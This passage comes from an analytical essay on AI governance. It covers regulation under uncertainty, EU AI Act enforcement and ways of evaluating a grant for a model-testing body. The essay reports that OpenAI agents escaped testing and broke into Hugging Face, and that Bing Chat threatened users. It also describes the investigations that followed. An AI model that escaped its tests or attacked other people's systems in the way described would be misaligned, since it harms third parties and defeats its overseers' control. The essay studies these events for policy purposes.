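Supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to act before these gaps close. Governments would encourage tests before release, including tests by outsiders, who should disclose whether the company pays them, how much time and access they had, and whether they may publish bad results. Supporters also want companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, harm to be monitored after release, and researchers who probe models in good faith to have legal protection, since companies' terms of service often forbid such work. Governments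 would also strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as computer security, and help scientists establish where they agree. The testing body would fit easily into this programme.

They also suggest deciding in advance which evidence would lead to which response. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared this to "if-then" commitments like those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. People who disagree about whether a model will ever become dangerous enough to trigger such a commitment can still agree on what to do if one does. However, Anthropic found that tests may not settle whether a model has become that dangerous. The approach also helps check sincerity, because someone who asks for more evidence but can't describe any that would persuade them may just be opposed to regulation.

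### The case against waiting for proof

In their reply to the 2024 article, Casper and his colleagues agree that evidence is essential but object to delaying the rules that would produce it.

One of their reasons is that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, but it will still describe them in subtly different language. Researchers examined safety tests for AI models and found that many of the tests mostly measured general ability.

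Unprecedented accidents leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch in 1986 that destroyed it. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row was

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, or 39%,

so those nine flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

The industry also pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That October, the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still didn't list those affiliations. The article should have disclosed the ties, though they don't make its argument wrong.

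The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner.

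All 15 goals that Casper and his colleagues propose concern process. Governments would create AI institutes and keep a register of advanced models. Developers would document each model's intended uses and the computing power behind it, their security and shutdown procedures, and their own assessment of the risks and plans for reducing them. They would also commission an independent assessment, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and label AI-generated content. Regulators would see all the documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

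They then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The counts below include proposals that hadn't become law. These proposals account for all six of Brazil's full or partial entries, both of the United States' partial entries and one of China's.

| Jurisdiction (February 2025) | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
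| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

These totals show where the rules had the largest gaps. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, which the testing body would carry out. The totals aren't a ranking of safety, because they count a rule about labels as much as a rule about incidents and don't measure enforcement.

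The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want outside tests, more disclosure, monitoring after release and protection for independent researchers, and both know that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They differ mainly over how urgent these measures are and how strongly a lack of evidence counts against more restrictive ones.

Process rules can still go wrong. Casper and his colleagues consider the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but an audit can falsely reassure a regulator. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, in case the documents are used in court. A company that must report every danger it finds may therefore search less thoroughly. To address this, they propose requiring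 companies to assess dangers as well as report them, which works only if someone outside the company can recognise a poor assessment.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and AI

Casper and colleagues illustrate how familiar the demand for evidence is by comparing the letter to Newsom with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The three sound very similar. But a request for more evidence can be reasonable at first and later become an excuse, so the comparison depends on what people knew at the time.

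In 1964, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker was about nine or ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop it. Biologists couldn't yet explain step by step how smoke turned a healthy cell cancerous, but that gap was a poor reason for officials to wait, because the proof of harm was already strong.

The evidence on climate change in 1985, the other date they give, was nearly the reverse, with a well-understood mechanism and a rough estimate of the effect's size but little observed harm. Scientists had understood for about a century how carbon dioxide traps heat, and an American scientific panel had estimated in 1979 that doubling the amount in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. But scientists hadn't yet clearly separated human-made warming from natural variation in the temperature record.

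For AI, the comparison depends on the danger. Sexual deepfakes resemble tobacco, because their victims can describe what happened to them. Evidence about loss of control has grown since the dispute began. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that during tests in 2026, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 autonomous agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is direct evidence that AI agents can escape a test and damage other people's systems. It is much weaker evidence about human extinction, because there is no record of harm like tobacco's and no theory like the greenhouse effect that would give even a rough estimate of the risk.

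The tobacco analogy is better evidence about companies' motives. Tobacco firms kept asking for more research after the research was already good, so their requests were little evidence of the state of the science. If a threatened industry asks for more evidence 90% of the time whether or not a danger is real, its request should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

Casper and his colleagues also chose cases in which the alarm proved right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes a case that turned out differently. The US government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects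 online banking and shopping. A few chosen examples can't show how often early alarms about technology are right.

### A reporting rule, an audit and a ban

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it loses by being wrong. The invented figures below compare three responses to a possible danger from advanced models.

| Measure | Net gain if the danger is real | Loss if it isn't | Chance of danger needed to beat doing nothing |
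|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Outsiders must audit each model | 35 | 5 | 12.5% |
| A ban on releasing the models | 40 | 60 | 60% |

The last column is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Two people who put the danger at 10% and 90% will disagree about the ban, but both should support the reporting rule, so the government can adopt that rule without settling how likely the danger is.

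A ban also has to beat the other measures. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the ban is better than the audit only when

40*p* − 60(1 − *p*) > 35*p* − 5(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above about 92%. A legislator who is 70% sure of the danger would be right to prefer a ban to doing nothing, and right to reject it if she could have an audit instead.

Reversibility changes the figures in two ways. The ban's loss of 60 units might consist of 6 units a year for ten years, because nobody can repeal it sooner. If it lapsed after two years unless the legislature renewed it, a mistaken ban would cost 12 units, and it would beat doing nothing at

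12 / (40 + 12) ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the danger would cause permanent harm, so that the ban's gain was 400 units, then at 13% even the ten-year version would beat doing nothing. People who call for precaution or restraint often both appeal to irreversibility, and they need to specify which side's mistake would be harder to correct.

The audit's threshold depends on audits catching real dangers. If poor audits made regulators less watchful, the gain of 35 units could become a loss, and no probability of danger would justify the rule. Legislators considering an audit law therefore need evidence about auditors as much as about AI. A public register could help by listing each auditor's qualifications, methods and paying clients, though a listing wouldn't prove that an auditor finds flaws.

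These sums leave out coercion. A ban restricts people who may have done nothing wrong, and a small expected gain doesn't show that the government is entitled to impose it. Kapoor and Narayanan would require more evidence for a measure that acts on harm people expect but haven't observed, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They would also require more when a less restrictive alternative exists. A reporting rule passed by a legislature has almost none of these features, while a president's ban on a model because criminals might misuse it would have the first three.

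Kapoor and Narayanan's second feature has less force after the attack on Hugging Face. They were thinking mainly of malicious users, and argued that restrictions on AI companies punish the toolmaker for someone else's crime. In this case, an AI company's own agents did the damage during its tests, with no outside criminal involved, so a rule about how companies contain their tests would apply to the people responsible.

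### Whether estimates of existential risk should count

The thresholds above are useful only to someone who can quantify the danger. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for existential risk reliably enough to guide governments. They say forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, because the other ways of justifying a probability don't work for this risk. A car insurer can count past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened before. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small ones, but no such theory exists for technology and politics.

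Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave a figure close to zero. They had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

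Past accuracy won't identify the best forecaster either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of questions expose her mistake, and her average Brier score is worse by

0.01 × (0.01² / 3) ≈ 0.0000003.

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to notice the difference, assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores in much the same way, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. That is still more than anyone is likely to answer, and skill at ordinary questions might not carry over to questions about extinction.

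An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities let everyone see who has been right about AI progress and complement other tools such as scenarios. Like Lewis's forecasting record, this argument supports forecasts that people can check within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept, but not estimates of extinction risk.

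Another reader answered that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, yet they also say nobody can estimate that risk. Their argument that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom supports a presumption against bans, but it isn't evidence that bans would make extinction more likely.

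Their objection also applies only to governments, which must justify coercion to people who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. The foundation doesn't coerce anyone, so it may use a rough estimate that a legislature shouldn't.

They want governments to build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists policies they expect to be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, technical experts in government, incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection. The reasoning resembles robust decision making, without the computer model. They also want gathering evidence to be a goal in its own right, so that officials would judge any AI policy partly by how much it lets people learn.

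Resilience has a good record in computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended, and that American governments have been poor at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires. Resilience is therefore a weaker argument against restrictions than it would be if governments were already doing that work.

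Some of their proposals also depend on which view of AI is right. They favour making capable models widely available, so that defenders can use them and power doesn't concentrate in a few companies. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government considering this proposal therefore has to judge how likely such a system is.

### What the European Union can now find out

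The European Union is testing whether rules can produce the missing evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

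These powers range from asking questions to banning models from the market, and the Commission intends to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. So far it has kept to the milder powers. It first asked the largest companies how they use external experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release. On 6 November it then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which affected Europe. ECO reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described investigations as a possible later step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how the companies have changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

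Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. This is a practical argument for outside testers, and Virkkunen says the Act already requires companies with very capable models to use external experts.

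The law's reach is also unclear. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the tests in which the agents escaped. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A company could challenge that reading. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that a narrow interpretation would leave similar incidents unreported.

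The Commission must also be able to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, an AI policy organization, that found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' declarations about, for example, computing power and test results.

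Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. A ban is the most coercive of the three measures, but supporters of this one don't need a theory about outcomes in 2046, because the victims are known and an overly broad rule would block few legitimate uses.

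### Reasons that don't depend on the long run

Some governance work, such as the ban on sexual deepfakes, prevents present harm. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes one group of scholars who think regulators should concentrate on such harm, including surveillance, biased decisions and the exploitation of workers, instead of speculating about distant catastrophes. The testing body would prevent present harm if it found a flaw next year that would have let somebody break into a hospital's network. Preventing such harm is a reason to fund the testing body even if DiGiovanni is right about the long run, but it supports only the tests that protect people soon. A foundation that relied on this reason alone should ask the applicants to spend less on hypothetical future models.

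Accountability is a separate reason to require incident reports, records that a court can examine and protection for employees who speak up. A company whose agents break into somebody else's computers owes the victim an explanation, whether or not the explanation prevents another attack. But accountability justifies very little of the research that the testing body would do on models that haven't harmed anyone.

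People also have a claim to know what companies are exposing them to, so that they can choose as consumers and voters. Developers sometimes object that disclosure will lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues answer that tougher rules would follow only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This is a convincing defence of openness in general, but it doesn't show that voters will choose well or cover findings that someone could use to build a weapon.

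Information can also be valuable because it informs upcoming decisions. The Commission may soon have to decide whether to restrict a model, and a reliable test could keep officials from restricting a safe model or allowing a dangerous one, provided they would act on the result. LawAI argues more broadly for government capacity that keeps options open under uncertainty. Its argument assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so it relies on a forecast, but over a much shorter period than a claim about the distant future would require.

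None of these reasons shows that the testing body is the best use of $1 million. Tarsney's comparison put the yield of public health programmes at about 10,000 healthy life years for that sum. Suppose the worst accident the testing body might prevent in the next few years would kill 1,000 people, each of whom would lose 40 years of life. To do as much good as the health programmes, the testing body would have to lower the chance of that accident by

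10,000 / (1,000 × 40) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points,

which is hard to believe. If the accident would kill a million people, a reduction of one in 4,000 would be enough. The foundation would then need to estimate the chance of a disaster with no precedent, and how much one organization could change it, so part of the problem it had hoped to avoid by ignoring the long run would return. A government has an easier case to make, because it has a duty to protect its residents from dangerous products, and that duty doesn't depend on whether the same money would save more lives abroad.

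## How to check governance work before its long-run results are known

Whatever persuades the foundation to fund the testing body, it will have to decide in two or three years whether to renew the funding, before anyone knows whether the body has made 2046 any safer. The accountability argument for a causal chain starts from this problem. If no result could count against a project, its supporters can't tell whether it is useless, and it may continue because they like it.

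Suppose companies delay three models after reading the body's reports. The body's supporters will say the tests work. If companies delay none, the supporters may say that companies now build safer models because they expect a test. Either explanation could be true, but people who are ready to give both can't learn from the number of delays whether the tests work.

Funders of nuclear security have the same difficulty. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) quotes James McKeon, a programme officer at Carnegie Corporation, as saying one could call it "a success every single day that a nuclear weapon is not used". He added that the funders wanted to be more specific. They need a more specific measure because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so every grant made since then would count as a success, whether or not it helped.

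The accountability argument is a good reason to name results that would change the foundation's mind, but a weaker reason to demand a causal chain that reaches 2046, because nobody can observe the last steps before the next grant is due. An applicant who clearly lists results for the next two years but has a vague long-run story is easier to hold to account than one who has a detailed story but no such list.

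### Results that come early enough

Evaluators face a similar problem with foresight exercises, which help organizations prepare for several possible futures. BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for evaluators, suggests measuring the quality of the work, which they can see immediately, and whether it informs decisions. It also advises asking what an exercise contributed to an outcome with many causes.

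In *Choosing between simpler and more complex versions of a Theory of Change* (2021), the evaluator Rick Davies suggests that an activity's share of all the influences on an outcome shrinks as the outcome gets further away in time. He expects it to shrink with social distance too, meaning the number of people information has to pass through. The testing body might be one of four influences on whether a company delays a model next spring, and one of four hundred on how governments treat AI in 2046. An evaluator can interview the people behind four influences, so the foundation should look most closely at early decisions by people who deal with the testers directly.

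### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis, a six-step method for evaluating programmes where experiments aren't possible. Suppose the testing body reports a flaw in a company's model, and a month later the company postpones the model's release.

1. **Set the question.** Did the report contribute to the postponement?
2. **Write down the theory of change, its assumptions and the rival explanations.** The company may have postponed the model because its new data centre was late.
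3. **Gather the evidence that already exists**, such as release schedules and minutes of meetings.
4. **Write the contribution story and look for its weak points.** Perhaps nobody knows whether the chief executive read the report.
5. **Collect more evidence on those points.**
6. **Revise the story**, or give it up if a rival explains the facts better.

Under this method, the report can count as a cause of the postponement without being the only one. The postponement might also have needed a safety chief willing to argue for delay and a competitor that was running late too. If the company would have released the model on time had any one of the three been missing, then each made the difference. But if a different funder had paid for each, all three funders could claim the whole postponement, and a foundation that added up such claims would count three postponements instead of one.

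A contribution story can also be persuasive but wrong, especially if the grantee writes it. The second step is important because the late data centre may explain the evidence as well as the hopeful explanation does.

### Process tracing

Process tracing deals with this weakness. An investigator studies a single event, lists the possible explanations, and works out what traces each would have left. Before looking for these traces, she estimates how likely each one would be under each explanation.

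Suppose the trustee thinks there is a 30% chance that the testing body influenced the postponement. An internal memo that repeats the report's main finding would exist and turn up 80% of the time if the body had influenced the decision, and 20% of the time if it hadn't, since the company's own staff might have found the same flaw. If she finds the memo, the chance of influence becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

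If she looks and there is no memo, it falls to about 10%. Other traces would change her mind by different amounts.

| Trace | Likely if the body had influence | Likely if it had none | Belief if she finds it | Belief if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo repeating the finding | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Proof that the chief executive received the report | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Email from her giving the report as the reason | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

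Political scientists call proof of receipt a hoop test, because failing it nearly rules out a claim, while passing it adds little support. The email is a "smoking gun". Finding it would nearly confirm the claim, but not finding it would barely weaken the claim, since executives seldom write such things down.

The search for the memo has a 38% chance of success, and the two possible answers average out at the belief she started with:

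0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% ≈ 30%.

This holds for any honest search. A trustee who expects to become more confident whatever she finds has made a mistake, which is the accountability argument stated mathematically.

Two errors can make the evidence look better than it is. A second memo, if it were independent of the first, would raise the chance of influence from 63% to 87%, but if its writer had only copied the first it would add nothing. The other error is to search many decisions and report only the successes. If the testing body influenced none of ten decisions, and each had a 20% chance of producing a memo anyway, the chance of finding at least one is

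1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The trustee should therefore pick the decisions herself, or ask for all ten.

### Judging the organization instead of the plan

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that funders should judge political work one project at a time. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both had years of research, broad coalitions and a lot of money. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, and they suggest the difference may have been mainly luck.

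Teles and Schmitt also distrust fixed plans, because opponents adapt. A group that promises a minor law as its first milestone may get it passed, but politicians may then consider the problem solved and opponents may begin to organize. Teles and Schmitt would rather judge an organization by whether it notices changes, drops tactics that have stopped working, and has the attention of influential people. They count staff turnover as a success when young employees leave for more influential jobs. The asset-decision model leads to similar advice, because under that model what a project leaves behind is part of its value.

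They also want funders to judge a whole portfolio over a long period. This can count against a funder, but only slowly. Suppose good grants each have a 5% chance of a visible success, poor ones have 1%, and the foundation starts with even odds that its portfolio consists of good ones. If twenty grants produce no success, the chance that they are good falls only to

0.95²⁰ / (0.95²⁰ + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 30%.

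After a hundred grants without a success, it would be under 2%. A foundation that makes five grants in AI governance will learn very little this way.

Assessments of organizations can also reward reputation. Teles and Schmitt warn that competitors may judge each other too harshly, friends may be too generous, and all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. If eight of ten specialists recommend a testing body to a foundation, but six are repeating what they heard from the other two, the foundation has only two independent opinions in favour of that body. Access to powerful people, which General Groves had, is a sign of influence but doesn't show that a group does good.

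A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review proposes scoring advocacy projects on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to complement expert judgement. These scores are still judgements, but if staff record them before the result is known, a colleague can later check whether their confidence was justified.

### Carnegie and the Nunn-Lugar programme

Accounts differ on how much foundations helped to secure the Soviet nuclear arsenal. According to the Commonwealth Club, a Californian public forum, scholars funded mainly by Carnegie conceived the whole approach. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study published by Open Philanthropy, Soskis (2013) separates three possible contributions: paying for the research, bringing the researchers and senators together, and supporting the field for a decade beforehand.

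The best evidence is a comparison with an earlier bill. Senator Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had proposed similar help for the Soviet Union, but the White House gave little support and critics saw it as foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the bill on 13 November 1991. Six days later, Ash Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar on his report, and two days after that he briefed a group of 16 senators. Later that month, the Senate passed the new version 86 to 8. Several senators had changed their minds, and Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt reversal they had seen in the Senate.

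However, other things had changed besides the briefing. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat, and the new proposal focused on weapons. Soviet officials and analysts had also come to Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help, and one interviewee Soskis cites said nothing would have happened without them. Carter and his colleague William Perry later admitted that some senators at the second briefing had other reasons for their support.

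Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the briefing was decisive. She thinks the reversal was 90% likely if the briefing was decisive, and 45% likely if Lugar's support, the narrower bill and the Soviet visitors were enough without it. The reversal should then raise her odds only to two to one, or 67%, because the rival explanation also made it fairly likely.

The strongest claim, that the scholars gave the senators the idea, fails a hoop test. Carter recalled that a similar scheme was already under way, and Nunn had returned from Moscow in August worried about the weapons. The claim that the work sped up the law is better supported. Soskis thinks a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly later, and the Soviet Union broke up within weeks of the vote.

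A former member of the Harvard project gave an account that resembles contribution analysis. Congress might have had little to put in a law without the research, and the research would not have become policy without the senators' skill. The two sides might never have met without earlier relationships. The foundations could claim some credit for the research and the relationships, but not for the senators' skill.

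Those relationships had taken years to build. Carnegie Corporation (2012) describes a programme on avoiding nuclear war that it started in 1983 to study superpower relations and strengthen institutions in the field. Nobody in 1983 could have predicted the bill of 1991. This slow work most resembles what the testing body would do, but Soskis found it less well documented than the briefings. Still, a Carnegie trustee in 1988 could have checked whether senators and Soviet experts attended the meetings and returned for later ones.

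Many of the surviving accounts come from Carnegie, its grantees or the two senators. Carnegie helped pay for the senators' trip to the former Soviet Union in March 1992. Because these sources are connected, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. Private notes from a senator who changed sides would be better evidence.

The case also shows how an early check can mislead. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, published a critique arguing that the programme had done "relatively little" and had not achieved its central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. The programme eventually dismantled thousands of warheads, which suggests that making further funding conditional on early destruction would have ended it too soon.

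### The investigations after the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a closer comparison for the testing body. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had been preparing for something like it without knowing what would happen. In February it began a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies shared their most capable internal models and confidential information with METR, and had privately reported incidents to it.

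When the attack became public, METR therefore had an experienced staff and a working relationship with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wanted investigators to answer, the access they would need, and OpenAI's announcement that it would work with METR. The two organizations agreed on terms on 29 July, and the report appeared on 26 August. A new organization would have struggled to hire staff in that time.

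Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and took no payment. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they could state whether anything important was missing.

Six of the seven questions Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer closely resembled ones METR had published beforehand, which is fairly clear evidence that METR influenced the investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The omissions also help show how much influence METR had. It had asked for investigators to run all the models involved and study how training had produced the behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and the agreement excluded its training, OpenAI's safeguards and the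 company's plans to prevent another incident.

Their access also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Each visit led them to expand and revise the report substantially, so the original plan would have produced a much poorer account. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes and ran on one of the models involved in the attack.

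This is good evidence that an existing body can produce an independent account quickly. It is much weaker evidence for the link in the causal chain where someone makes a different decision because of that account. OpenAI used the findings in its own report, but the investigators had agreed not to judge its remedies. METR also can't claim credit for everything the public learned, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating too, and another outside group might have done the work if METR hadn't existed.

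METR gained deeper access later in the year, this time at Anthropic. It studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. This public disagreement is some evidence of independence. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

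The dates don't support crediting the August investigation with this deeper access. METR's work on Anthropic's data started in mid-August, before the OpenAI report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the work had begun "well before" the company's pledge to host outside evaluators and was separate from it. The attack may have made that pledge more likely, but public alarm and the company's own incidents may have done so too.

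### Five checks for the testing body

Before paying, the foundation can write down five things, each in a form that a later result could contradict.

| Check | What the foundation writes down | What would count against the work |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Safety teams at four companies and technical staff at two regulators | They can't name anything they used a report for |
| Assumptions | Companies won't control what the testers publish | A contract gives a company a veto |
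| Forecasts | A 70% chance that three companies give access within a year | The forecasts are repeatedly too hopeful |
| Harm | Regulators may ask fewer questions after a clean report | They do |
| Stopping | Two missed milestones in a row, or one concealed result | Either happens |

Forecasts are more useful when staff estimate the chance of success both with and without the grant. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that three companies will give access if they make the grant. Success would be almost no evidence that the grant mattered if they put the chance without it at 65%, but good evidence if they put it at 10%. They should write down both numbers before anyone knows the outcome.

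Someone besides the grantee should look for harm, even when the work seems to be going well. For example, the foundation could ask regulators each year what they did after a clean report. It should also consider harm to the testing body. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for AI models in March, one of two notable security incidents that year. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organization that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

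A stopping condition should depend on how much a bad result reveals. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that the testing body is sound. A sound body meets a yearly milestone 80% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. After one miss, the chance that it is sound falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 30%.

Suppose another year of funding is worth 50 units if the body is sound and −20 if it is unsound. After one miss, the chance that the body is sound is 30%, so continuing is still worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 20 = 1 unit. After a second, independent miss, the chance falls to 11% and continuing is worth about −12 units, so two misses are a reasonable limit. A sound body would almost never conceal a dangerous result, so a single case of concealment is enough reason to stop funding.

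Political victories make poor milestones. Teles and Schmitt point out that a cause can stay off the agenda for many years and then move quickly, so a funder who stops after two years without a new law will abandon some of the best groups. The testing body has more control over whether it hires good staff, finds flaws planted in a trial model and publishes bad news than over whether a law passes.

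### How targets distort the work

A measure that works well as evidence can become useless once money depends on it. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw. The testing body can examine 10 models thoroughly, with a 60% chance of catching a flaw in each model that has one, or 40 models quickly, with a 5% chance. The expected number of flaws it catches is

10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 with thorough tests, and 40 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.2 with quick ones.

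If the foundation rewards the number of models tested, the body can quadruple its score while catching a third as many flaws.

Organizations can game other targets too. A body that needs four access agreements by December may accept one that lets the company approve the body's reports. A body that must show companies followed its advice may recommend changes they were already planning. Stopping conditions create a similar risk, because testers who expect to lose their funding over a mistake have a reason to hide it.

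The foundation can reduce this problem by having an outside expert examine a few randomly chosen tests in depth, and by not tying payment to a single number. Teles and Schmitt describe conservative American foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking for measurements. Reading the work is harder to cheat than counting reports, but it requires staff who can judge the work, and AI grantmakers are short of them.

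### How far the checks satisfy the trustee

A trustee who asks for a causal chain might mean any of four things, and the checks help most with one of them, a plausible mechanism. Within two years she can learn whether companies grant access, whether the tests find planted flaws and whether anybody reads the reports. If one of these links fails, she will know which one.

They can also give fairly strong proof about particular decisions, as long as companies keep records and let somebody see them. This proof doesn't cover the effects of those decisions.

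These checks are least useful for estimating the size of an effect. Officials could count the warheads that the Nunn-Lugar programme dismantled, but nobody could measure how much the programme reduced the chance of a nuclear explosion, or how much each of the senators, scholars, foundations and Soviet visitors contributed to that reduction. The testing body's effects would be even harder to count.

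As for whether the effect is good, the answer depends on how closely near results are connected to distant ones. Suppose the trustee thinks the testing body has a 60% chance of doing good in the long run if it does good in the next five years, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Five years of excellent results might raise her confidence in its near-term value from 60% to 95%. Her confidence in its long-run value would rise only from

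0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56% to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 59.5%.
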